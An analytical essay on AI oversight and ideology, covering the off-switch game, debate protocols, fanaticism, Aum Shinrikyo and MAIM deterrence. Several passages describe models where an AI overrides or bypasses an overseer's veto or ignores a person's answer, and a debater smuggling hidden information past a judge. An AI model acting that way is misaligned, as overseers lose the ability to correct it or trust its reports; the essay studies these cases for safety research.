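When the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine should defer only to someone who is wrong less often than its own best guess. Its reason to defer therefore shrinks as it gets better at predicting what people want. A machine that is certain of what a person wants should defer only if that person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, giving the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch.

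The last row is more encouraging, because a small chance of disaster justifies deferring even to an unreliable person. But the machine has to include that disaster in its estimates, and its estimates may be wrong. If it is 99% sure that an act is good when the true probability is 80%, it will overrule a person who errs 5% of the time, even though deferring is worth 7.5 and acting is worth 6.

For people who err by softmax choice, and a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from deferring:

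gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an act worth U, and π′ is how fast that probability rises with U. A correction is any case where the person overrides the machine's best guess. The machine does better by deferring when it is very unsure and the person's decisions closely track the value of the act. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell-curve and softmax assumptions as typically unrealistic, and works out what the machine does for any pattern of machine beliefs and human errors.

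Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible. A machine with exaggerated doubts about what people want will choose badly among the acts it could propose, and the resulting loss grows with the number of possible acts.

### What the machine has to be like

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the machine might not defer even to a rational person. One reason is that it may not value learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, but his proof covers only agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can prefer not to learn, since evidence is sometimes misleading. An agent with imprecise probabilities can also prefer not to learn. Developers might choose either design out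 of caution, and would then lose the guarantee that the machine will choose to learn from them.

It is also hard to justify certainty that a physical machine will update correctly, since it may malfunction and usually has to approximate. If the machine assigns any probability to updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information. The guarantee therefore fails, though such situations may be rare.

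The machine may also doubt that the person's answer reveals what the person wants. In one of Neth's examples, an AI assistant called Rob could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Waiting for a perfectly reliable answer is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that Alice wants the hotel, and it is then worth 45 on average. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. Alice's answer might mislead Rob because the phone line is bad, because she is lying, or because she is deceiving herself.

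Rob could instead ask Alice and remain free to ignore her answer. In this model, that is never worse than booking without asking, but at ε = 2% Rob would book no matter what Alice said. A machine can therefore have an incentive to learn from people without having one to obey them.

If Rob's beliefs are accurate, Alice does better on average when Rob ignores her, so ignoring her is hard to call a failure. But designers made the machine uncertain because they couldn't write down what people want, and they now have to give it the right starting beliefs about those wants, which may be just as difficult. Neth borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a plan would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange. A machine that was confident enough about our tastes would carry out the plan without asking.

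### Allowing for bounded people

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* rebuilds the game with a more realistic human. The person first sends the machine a set of choices, which are noisy when two options are close in value. The machine estimates the person's utilities from these choices and then decides whether to defer. With a bounded person, the machine accepts supervision only if it tracks its uncertainty about what the person wants, though tracking it does not guarantee that the machine will accept supervision.

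The paper also reports 1,000 simulations in which the machine saw 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Three others that represented their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions even though two used rough approximations. This partly answers the worry about machines that can't update exactly. But the machine in the model still maximizes expected utility and has correct information about how noisy the person's choices are, so the simulations leave open the possibility that a machine misjudges the person.

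A rational person may also have preferential gaps, which are pairs of options they can't compare. If they are forced to choose between such options, their choices look like errors, as with human raters, so a machine that is sure of its estimates will avoid their supervision. Letting people answer that they can't compare the options removes the problem.

For shutdown itself, the paper proposes a rule that doesn't depend on the person's reliability. The machine ranks obeying the shutdown instruction above everything else, so no amount of success at its task can make up for disobeying. Like the ideologue who refuses to trade a cause for anything, this machine violates the continuity axiom. The paper acknowledges that absolute priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a machine that gave absolute priority to not killing anyone might refuse to drive. According to the paper,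 shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare a safe way to stop, such as having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

A machine that defers selectively has to know how often people err, and it can't learn this by watching them. In the model from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the machine observes only a person's behaviour, which a planner produces from a reward function. The reward function gives the value of each act in each situation, and the planner contains all the person's biases.

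Suppose a woman drinks tea instead of coffee every morning. She might prefer tea and choose well, prefer coffee and always choose badly, or have no preference and act from habit. All three explanations predict tea tomorrow, so watching her for more mornings won't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function can explain any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. If a machine infers preferences from behaviour without further assumptions, whatever it does might turn out to be at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done.

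The softmax formula has the same ambiguity. A person who chooses tea 73% of the time could have β = 1 and prefer tea by 1, or β = 5 and prefer it by 0.2. They could also have β = −1 and prefer coffee by 1, which would mean they tend to choose the option they like less.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, fails when we try to infer a person's preferences from her behaviour. "She values doing exactly what she does, and does it perfectly" takes hardly more words than a description of her behaviour. Reversing both her preferences and her competence makes any explanation barely longer. The explanation we would accept is much longer, because it has to include the details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

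To infer what a person wants from their behaviour, the machine needs assumptions about how people choose, which it can't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some of them, since we often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if the machine assumes softmax choice with a known β, and knows how the person weighs future rewards and what each act leads to, behaviour determines the reward function except for a term that depends on the person's situation and not on the act.

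Such assumptions have to be close to the truth. People tend to discount the future hyperbolically, so they may plan to start saving next year and then change their minds when next year comes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a machine generally can't learn enough from the behaviour of such people to work out what would be best for them.

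In practice, inferring people's preferences from their behaviour works well when we already know roughly what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, safety and scenery, which improved the recommended routes by 16–24%. Few travellers want to arrive late, so it is safe to assume they choose routes fairly well.

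Rawat and Rust also explain that economists and machine learning researchers use the same softmax formula but interpret the noise differently. In the economists' models, people choose perfectly, and their choices look random only because they know things that the observer doesn't. The same behaviour could fit either interpretation, but the interpretation affects whether a machine should let a person switch it off. A confident machine should sometimes overrule the person if the apparent randomness is error, but should defer if it reflects private knowledge.

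Observing a person's reasoning could help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet at poker, either because she wants Bob's money and expects to win or because she wants to flatter him and expects to lose. Her reasoning would show which, but only to someone who already knew what her thoughts referred to. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a machine that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

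### Debate and optimal play

A rational person can still fail to understand what a machine is proposing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to win a debate in front of a human judge. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

They illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes are below a million, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false too. Bob says which one, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue. After about 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If both sides play optimally, Alice can win only by giving the true total at the start.

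A debate could let a judge limited to quick calculations decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with moderate memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. Without the debate, the same judge could handle only questions whose answers come with a short proof.

Bob needs to be very capable for this to work, because he has to know which half is false. If he guesses each time, he will follow the lie through all 20 rounds only about once in a million debates. For ordinary questions, though, debate can tolerate many mistakes. Two equally skilled honest debaters should each win about half the time, so lying improves a debater's chances only if the opponent fails to refute more than half of all lies. Training also has to reach and keep this balance between honest debaters. Irving and colleagues mention that agents might learn to be honest, forget how to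 answer lies, and then lose to liars.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can present a long argument that contains a mistake without knowing where the mistake is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to point to the mistake. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody finds a specific error will accept false conclusions. Rejecting an argument whenever the opponent insists that it must contain an error would also exclude long, correct arguments. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

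Later debate protocols reduce the work required of the honest debater. In the original framework, an honest debater could need an exponential number of steps, meaning roughly that the work doubles each time the question gets slightly longer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. In one version, one debater, Alice, goes through the whole computation step by step, reporting a probability for each result. Her opponent, Bob, can challenge any step, and the judge checks only that one. This avoids obfuscation because nobody breaks the argument into ever smaller parts, but the computation must be short enough for Alice to go through in full.

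In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. He gives each smaller claim a probability, and Alice must then choose one and argue that his number is too high or too low. If one of 20 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each step 95%, and Alice can't tell which of his numbers to attack. The protocol also needs stability, which means roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Without stability, an honest prover may be unable to establish a true argument, which makes the protocol less useful. It is no less safe, because an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument.

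These protocols relax the assumptions about the debaters much more than the assumptions about the judge. The 2023 protocol treats human judgment as a random source that gives an independent answer each time, even to the same question. Repeating a question therefore cancels random errors but not a bias that all the answers share, and the protocol counts the biased answer as correct.

### What human judges do

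Two 2026 papers examine the human judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to each judge one AI debate about a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early claim to anchor the judge, arguing at greater length, using jargon, or reasoning fallaciously. The tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single trick.

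A shift of this size could change whether debaters do better by lying or being honest. If an honest opponent normally refutes 55% of lies, a liar wins 45% of the time and would do better to be honest. Adding 8.6 percentage points raises the liar's chances to 53.6%, which makes lying the better strategy. But honest debaters could use the same tricks, and the study didn't test what happens when both sides do. The researchers also kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average may exaggerate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, though debaters trained to win would also keep whatever worked.

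The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This suggests that speaking first is a large advantage and that the judges did little better than chance overall. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of the difference may come from which mysteries were easier. Judges who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't, though careful judges may simply have been more likely to mention it. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that direct judges to the evidence, and cite earlier experiments in which debate did help judges who lacked expertise or information.

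Even a correct verdict may not be enough for oversight, because a debater can usually win with many different sets of true claims and can choose the set that also serves a hidden aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) make this point in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* and prove a version of it for the 2023 protocol. The judge tolerates small errors in the reported probabilities, so a debater can shift each one slightly up or down to convey something unrelated to the question. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the debater still wins about as often. Checking for errors that persist over several rounds limits this but doesn't eliminate it.

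### The overseer with a creed

An ideologically driven overseer may never make a random mistake. Suppose such a person controls the off-switch in the earlier example, where acting at once is worth 6. If the overseer allows everything, deferring is also worth 6, so the machine gains nothing by deferring. If the overseer vetoes everything, deferring is worth 0, so the machine does better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a person's decision doesn't depend on the value of the act, deferring is never better than the machine's own best choice.

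That assumes the creed is not part of what the overseer values. Suppose a minister vetoes every nuclear power plant that an AI planner proposes. The minister may object to nuclear power on principle, so that a plant is worth −10 by the minister's own standards. Or the minister may want cheap, safe power and wrongly believe that every plant will explode, in which case a plant is worth +10. Letting the veto stand is worth 0, so the machine should bypass the veto if it assigns a higher probability to the second explanation than to the first. The minister's vetoes look the same either way, so the machine's decision depends on the assumptions it started with.

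If the creed does reflect the minister's values, the original theorem applies in full, and the machine will defer to the minister. It will help carry out a cruel policy as readily as a kind one. The theorem covers only whether a machine obeys its overseer, so it does not protect anyone else.

Debate doesn't help if the judge's creed already determines their answer, because AI systems trained to win will learn to argue from that creed. More capable debaters would only do this better, and adding judges who share the creed won't help.

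A machine that gives shutdown absolute priority stops when told to, whatever the reason. An overseer who vetoes everything makes the machine useless, but one who permits everything is more dangerous, because the machine can obey every instruction and still do harm if nobody tells it to stop.

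## What changes when an actor is driven by ideology?

An overseer driven by ideology can make every decision carefully and still leave the off-switch useless. The overseer might rationally pursue an extreme goal, refuse to trade some value for anything else, or protect some belief from evidence. People often call all three fanaticism. An extreme goal is compatible with ideal rationality, but the other two may not be.

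The sociologist Max Weber drew a related distinction in the early twentieth century. An instrumentally rational person compares the drawbacks of different means and their chances of success, and gives up a goal if the drawbacks are too great. A value-rational person acts because the act seems right in itself, whether or not it will succeed. Suppose a dockworker refuses to load weapons for a war, knowing that a colleague will load them anyway. The refusal won't stop the war, but it makes sense if the dockworker cares about not taking part. Such a person can still maximize expected utility, but offering a bonus to change the dockworker's mind may not have the expected effect.

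### When a better offer makes things worse

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and two colleagues, 2007) studied such responses in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. It surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they also rejected any trade over the issue, however much their people would gain. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about four in five of the refugees.

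Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. Here are two of the deals:

| | Deal for settlers | Deal for students |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, and there are two states | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem, and there are two states |
| With a material incentive | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel also pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years |
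| With a symbolic concession | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return | Israel also declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The material incentive made non-absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as the rational-agent model predicts, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. Among absolutist students, the symbolic concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 34%. Among absolutist settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters. The absolutists did not think the concession made the deal more likely to work, so they seem to have valued it for its own sake.

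These results don't fit the simplest model of a value that people won't trade away, in which an agent ranks Jerusalem first and money second. Such an agent should find the deal no worse when someone adds money to it. The absolutists apparently saw the money as turning the request from making peace into selling something sacred. Their preferences can be consistent if "gave up Jerusalem" and "sold Jerusalem" count as different outcomes. A negotiator who thinks the absolutists are holding out for a higher price will make things worse by raising the offer, and one who thinks nothing could move them will never try an apology.

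The researchers randomly assigned the deals but not who was an absolutist, so absolutists may also differ from other participants in ways that affect their reactions. The deals were also hypothetical, and people may not act as they say they would in a survey. However, Ginges and colleagues quote two prominent figures who spoke in similar terms. A Hamas spokesman wanted Israel to apologize for 1948 before negotiating over the right of return, and a former Israeli general wanted recognition of Israel as a Jewish state before making a deal.

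Atran later reported the same backfire effect among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, in a piece quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012). It appeared even for values that did not start out as religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. This evidence comes from the same group of researchers, so it is weaker support than an independent replication would be. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, had suggested that people abandon supposedly sacred values fairly easily. Ginges and colleagues attribute the difference to the unrealistic scenarios in those experiments. Both results could be right if people defend a value more firmly when their own homes and communities are at stake.

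### Ideal rationality can produce a fanatic

In decision theory, "fanaticism" is a technical term that doesn't imply hatred or dogma. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the view that, however large a sure gain and however small the chance of winning a gamble, some finite prize would make the gamble better. An expected utility maximizer whose utility has no upper limit accepts this. Offered a sure 100 units of utility or a one-in-a-million chance of a billion, it takes the gamble, because the expected utility is 1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000 rather than 100.

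Beckstead and Thomas show how reasonable steps can lead there. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living at all, and duly dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for comparing gambles must do at least one of three things:

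- sacrifice any sure gain for a tiny chance of a large enough prize, which they call recklessness;
- sometimes refuse a slightly lower chance of a prize, however much bigger the prize becomes, which they call timidity;
- give up transitivity.

The usual way to avoid recklessness is to cap utility. Suppose the utility of x units is x/(x + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The sure 100 then has a utility of about 0.09, while a one-in-a-million chance of any prize has an expected utility below 0.000001, so the agent takes the 100.

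The drawback of this utility function is timidity. An agent sure of 10 million units would refuse a 99.98% chance of any larger amount, even one a trillion times larger. Its choices can also depend on things it can't affect. Suppose the units are lives saved, and the agent can save 200 people for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 10,000. If nobody else has saved any lives, it saves the 200. If someone in a distant galaxy has already saved 10,000, it takes the gamble, because 200 more lives would barely raise its utility. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) adds that if the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, theories that put a limit on utility sometimes recommend gambles that are worse for some people and better for nobody.

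Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives, and that our intuitions about tiny probabilities are a poor guide. For example, jurors in one experiment were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. Other philosophers disagree. Russell examines the main arguments of Wilkinson and of Beckstead and Thomas in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), and Wilkinson answers Russell's objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Tarsney takes a middle position in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), arguing that rationality permits a range of attitudes to gambles on tiny probabilities.

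Nobody has shown that an ideally rational agent can't be a fanatic, and for AI safety that matters more than who is right. A perfectly rational planner who counts 10¹⁶ possible future people would value a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of extinction as highly as saving 10 million lives. If nothing else limited its choices, the planner would accept a war that killed five million people to get that reduction. Limiting utility prevents only gambles with tiny probabilities, so it wouldn't stop an ideologue who is confident of success.

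### How evidence can strengthen a false belief

A person with a motivated belief violates Bayes' rule by giving unwelcome evidence less weight than it deserves, often because the belief supports their income or their place in a group. Someone who assigns zero probability to the alternatives from the start can still follow the rule.

Suppose the head of an AI project thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system is safe. Five tests then give reassuring results and ten give worrying ones. Each reassuring result is twice as likely if the system is safe, and each worrying result is twice as likely if it isn't. The correct odds of safety are 2⁵ to 2¹⁰, or 1 to 32, so the probability falls to 3%. But if the head gives each worrying result a tenth of its proper weight, the ten together count as one. The odds become 2⁵ to 2, or 16 to 1, and the head is 94% sure that the system is safe. Twice as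 many tests with the same mix of results would raise that figure to 99.6%, so more testing would move the head further from the correct probability.

Motivated belief usually makes people worse at getting what they want, which gives their rivals an advantage. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and co-authors, notes that Nazi Germany's nuclear program suffered partly because the regime rejected "Jewish physics", and that the Islamic State wasted resources defending an unimportant town because of a prophecy about a final battle there. But the essay also describes regimes that kept dogma out of the work that brought them power, such as the Soviet Union, which built nuclear weapons, and Nazi Germany, which built the V-2 rocket. A leader's absurd beliefs about history are therefore weak evidence that the leader's engineers are incompetent.

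### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo combined apocalyptic beliefs with years of technical planning. After failing to win influence in elections, it set up a weapons laboratory in 1990, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. Members sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near American military bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament, but crude production had left the toxin harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, and residents complained of the smell, but no people were hurt.

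The sect had more success with chemical weapons. On March 20, 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The toll could have been much higher. Members had made the sarin in a hurry because they expected a police raid, so it was impure, and they released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas.

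*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) notes that the sect had difficulties despite its impressive resources and dedicated, highly motivated staff, and concludes that biological weapons may be much harder to make than many people had claimed. The sect's organization was part of the problem. The second edition of *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on accounts from insiders to study these difficulties. The strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund a weapons program, but it also distorted how members developed the weapons and judged their progress. The leader valued loyalty, and a loyal subordinate had little reason to report that the anthrax, a strain used in animal vaccines, didn't work.

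These failures did not make the sect give up, as Bleek notes in *CNS Issue Brief*. It may have persisted out of faith, but persisting was also compatible with instrumental rationality, since an attack that nobody notices has few consequences for the attacker. Aum's weaknesses saved many lives, but they may limit later groups less. An AI that gave competent technical advice could supply some of the skill Aum lacked, though it would help less if the group's leaders ignored advice that contradicted them.

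### Fanaticism as a long-term risk

In an essay online by early 2026, Althaus and co-authors argue that ideological fanaticism could also shape the distant future. They define it by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. By their count, it was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800, and fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period. They acknowledge that the death tolls are uncertain and that their choices about what to count as one event and which motives to call fanatical are debatable.

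In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader cites the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism to argue that imbalances of power cause atrocities whatever the conquerors believe. The authors reply that a dominant power can also keep the peace, so its values matter. Another reader, a sociologist from Indonesia, objects that ordinary instrumental reasoning can serve mass violence too, and cites Western support for the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66. The authors attribute that support to fanatical anti-communism. But if every atrocity by a moderate government counts as a lapse into fanaticism, the historical record can't show that moderates are safer.

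The definition also combines traits that can occur separately. The authors say a "Bayesian Nazi" would be less dangerous than a real one because he could change his mind. That is true if his hatred depends on false beliefs about race, which evidence could correct. If he wants other groups to suffer for its own sake, accurate beliefs would only help him plan how to harm them.

A survey of 3,082 people in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion, tested for a desire to punish people forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed that people should create hell if it doesn't exist, and also gave consistent answers to two other questions about punishing people forever. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did. These were online samples answering strange hypothetical questions, so the figures probably overstate how many people would act on such views.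 But even one person who would act on them could inflict such punishment if they controlled a very capable and obedient AI.

The authors still think fanatics are more likely to lose than win. The three governments they classify as clearly fanatical, those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, control about 0.5% of the world's economic output, and fanatics are bad at forming broad alliances. They also distinguish fanaticism from strong moral conviction, citing Martin Luther King, who rejected violence and stayed open to evidence. Some non-negotiable values make people safer to deal with, since an official who would refuse any bribe to help with a coup is harder to corrupt than one who would accept a large enough one.

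### Ideologies about AI

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, complain that extreme optimists and extreme pessimists dominate the debate about AI. Some of the views these two groups hold would change what an actor gains from building AI. Someone can hold such a view without being a fanatic, and each has a serious argument behind it.

Suppose an actor can race to build advanced AI or pause. Racing has a 0.7 probability of producing AI that people control and a 0.3 probability of producing AI that displaces humanity. The actor values control at 1, displacement at −10 and a pause at 0. The table shows how each view changes the decision.

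| View | What changes | Racing | Pausing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | Nothing | −2.3 | 0 | Pauses |
| AI should succeed humanity | Displacement is worth 1 | 1 | 0 | Races |
| Acceleration is a duty | A pause is worth −5 | −2.3 | −5 | Races |
| Only one's own side can be trusted | A pause lets a rival win, worth −4 | −2.3 | −4 | Races |
| AI must be stopped at any cost | Displacement has a probability of 0.99 | −9.89 | 0 | Pauses |

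All five actors maximize expected utility.

One ideology holds that AI should succeed humanity. In his 2023 talk "AI Succession", the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI will inevitably take over from humans and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. On this view, what matters is that intelligence continues, and people can hope AI will surpass them as parents hope their children will. Someone can hold this view without wanting people to die. Sutton is an influential scientist, but no government has adopted the view as policy, and it is hard to tell how many AI developers share it.

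The investor Marc Andreessen argued in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that accelerating AI is a duty because slowing it down would cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". If AI would cure major diseases, delay would harm people, but a rushed system might also harm people, and both harms have to be counted. The wish to move quickly has much more political support than Andreessen's moral claim. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that by 2025–2026 many political decisions were driven by AI's opportunities and not its risks.

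**Only one's own side can be trusted.** Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in the *Washington Post* in 2024 that either democracies or authoritarian states would lead in AI, with no third option. Someone can reasonably fear what a dictatorship would do with AI without assuming that their own government would use it well. Trusting only one's own side is probably the most influential of the four views, because it fits official American policy. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a critical opinion article, describes the government's goal as American "dominance" in AI, although President Trump had accepted some regulation by March 2026.

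**AI must be stopped, whatever the harm.** In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be prepared to enforce it with airstrikes on data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war. Space War reports that when someone asked him on Twitter how many people could die to prevent catastrophe, he replied that enough had to survive "to form a viable reproductive population". He later deleted the post. An actor with ordinary values could reason this way. If it expects displacement with 99% probability, it values an unchecked race at −9.89, and so would prefer even a war valued at −8. The danger is that the 99% estimate is wrong, in which case the war would kill people for nothing.

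This last view has shaped public debate more than policy. Amodei criticizes people who called for extreme action without enough evidence, and thinks they contributed to a backlash. AlgorithmWatch, which published Loi and colleagues' paper, argues that longtermism has powerful supporters and receives outsized resources. But longtermism is a broader school of thought that gives great weight to the distant future, and many longtermists reject extreme measures, so its funding doesn't show how much support those measures have.

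The actors in the table would also respond differently to new evidence. If tests showed that the true chance of displacement was 0.9, racing would be worth −8.9 to those who see acceleration as a duty or trust only their own side, and both would pause. If tests showed that it was 0.01, the actor who wants to stop AI whatever the consequences would race. The actor who welcomes succession would race in either case, because safety research measures the chance of an outcome this actor doesn't mind. Those who trust only their own side would also pause without new evidence about the technology if they could verify that their rival had paused too, because a pause would again be worth 0 to them.

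## Can states deter one another from racing to superintelligence if leaders misjudge?

A government that distrusts its rival and can't verify a pause might still hold back if it expects the rival to wreck its AI project. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang based a strategy on this expectation and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at almost every cognitive task. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

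### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, and might even neutralize their nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully, and they would also suffer if the state lost control of the AI.
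3. They therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds.
4. They are able to do so, because advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply of chips is fragile.
5. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the attempt.

The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, starting with covert operations that degrade training runs, then moving to overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the targeted state a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next.

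Unlike MAD, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to attack a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that threatening to strike first reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win that way.

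It is not always clear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. The original proposal says states are already approaching this standoff, while its proponents write in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that MAIM "will become the default regime". Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the two readings and gives the forecast about a 25% chance of being right. That is the product of Delaney's estimates for three conditions: China expects that American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless (70%), China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60%), and the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%). The recommendation could be right even if the forecast is wrong, since governments can choose to keep their AI projects visible and vulnerable.

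### The deterrence condition

Suppose a leader gains W if a bid for superintelligence succeeds and loses L if a rival sabotages it. Holding back is worth 0, and q is the probability of sabotage that stops the bid. A leader who maximizes expected utility holds back when

qL > (1 − q)W

or, equivalently, when q is greater than W / (W + L). With W = 100 and L = 50, the threshold is 100/150, or about 0.67.

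A leader who thinks q is 0.5 when it is really 0.8 expects to gain 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25, and so races. The true expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20. This leader follows the theory's decision rule but has the wrong value for q. The opposite error helps deterrence, because a leader who thinks q is 0.8 when it is 0.5 passes up a bid with an expected value of 25. A bluff can therefore work, but a real capability doesn't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. This makes it hard to deter with cyberattacks, because demonstrating a weakness in a rival's data centre helps the rival fix it.

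The threshold also depends heavily on what the leader wants and fears:

| Leader | W | L | Holds back if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Values victory ten times as much | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| Would lose little more from sabotage than from stopping | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Sees a 20% risk of losing control of the AI | 20 | 50 | 29% |

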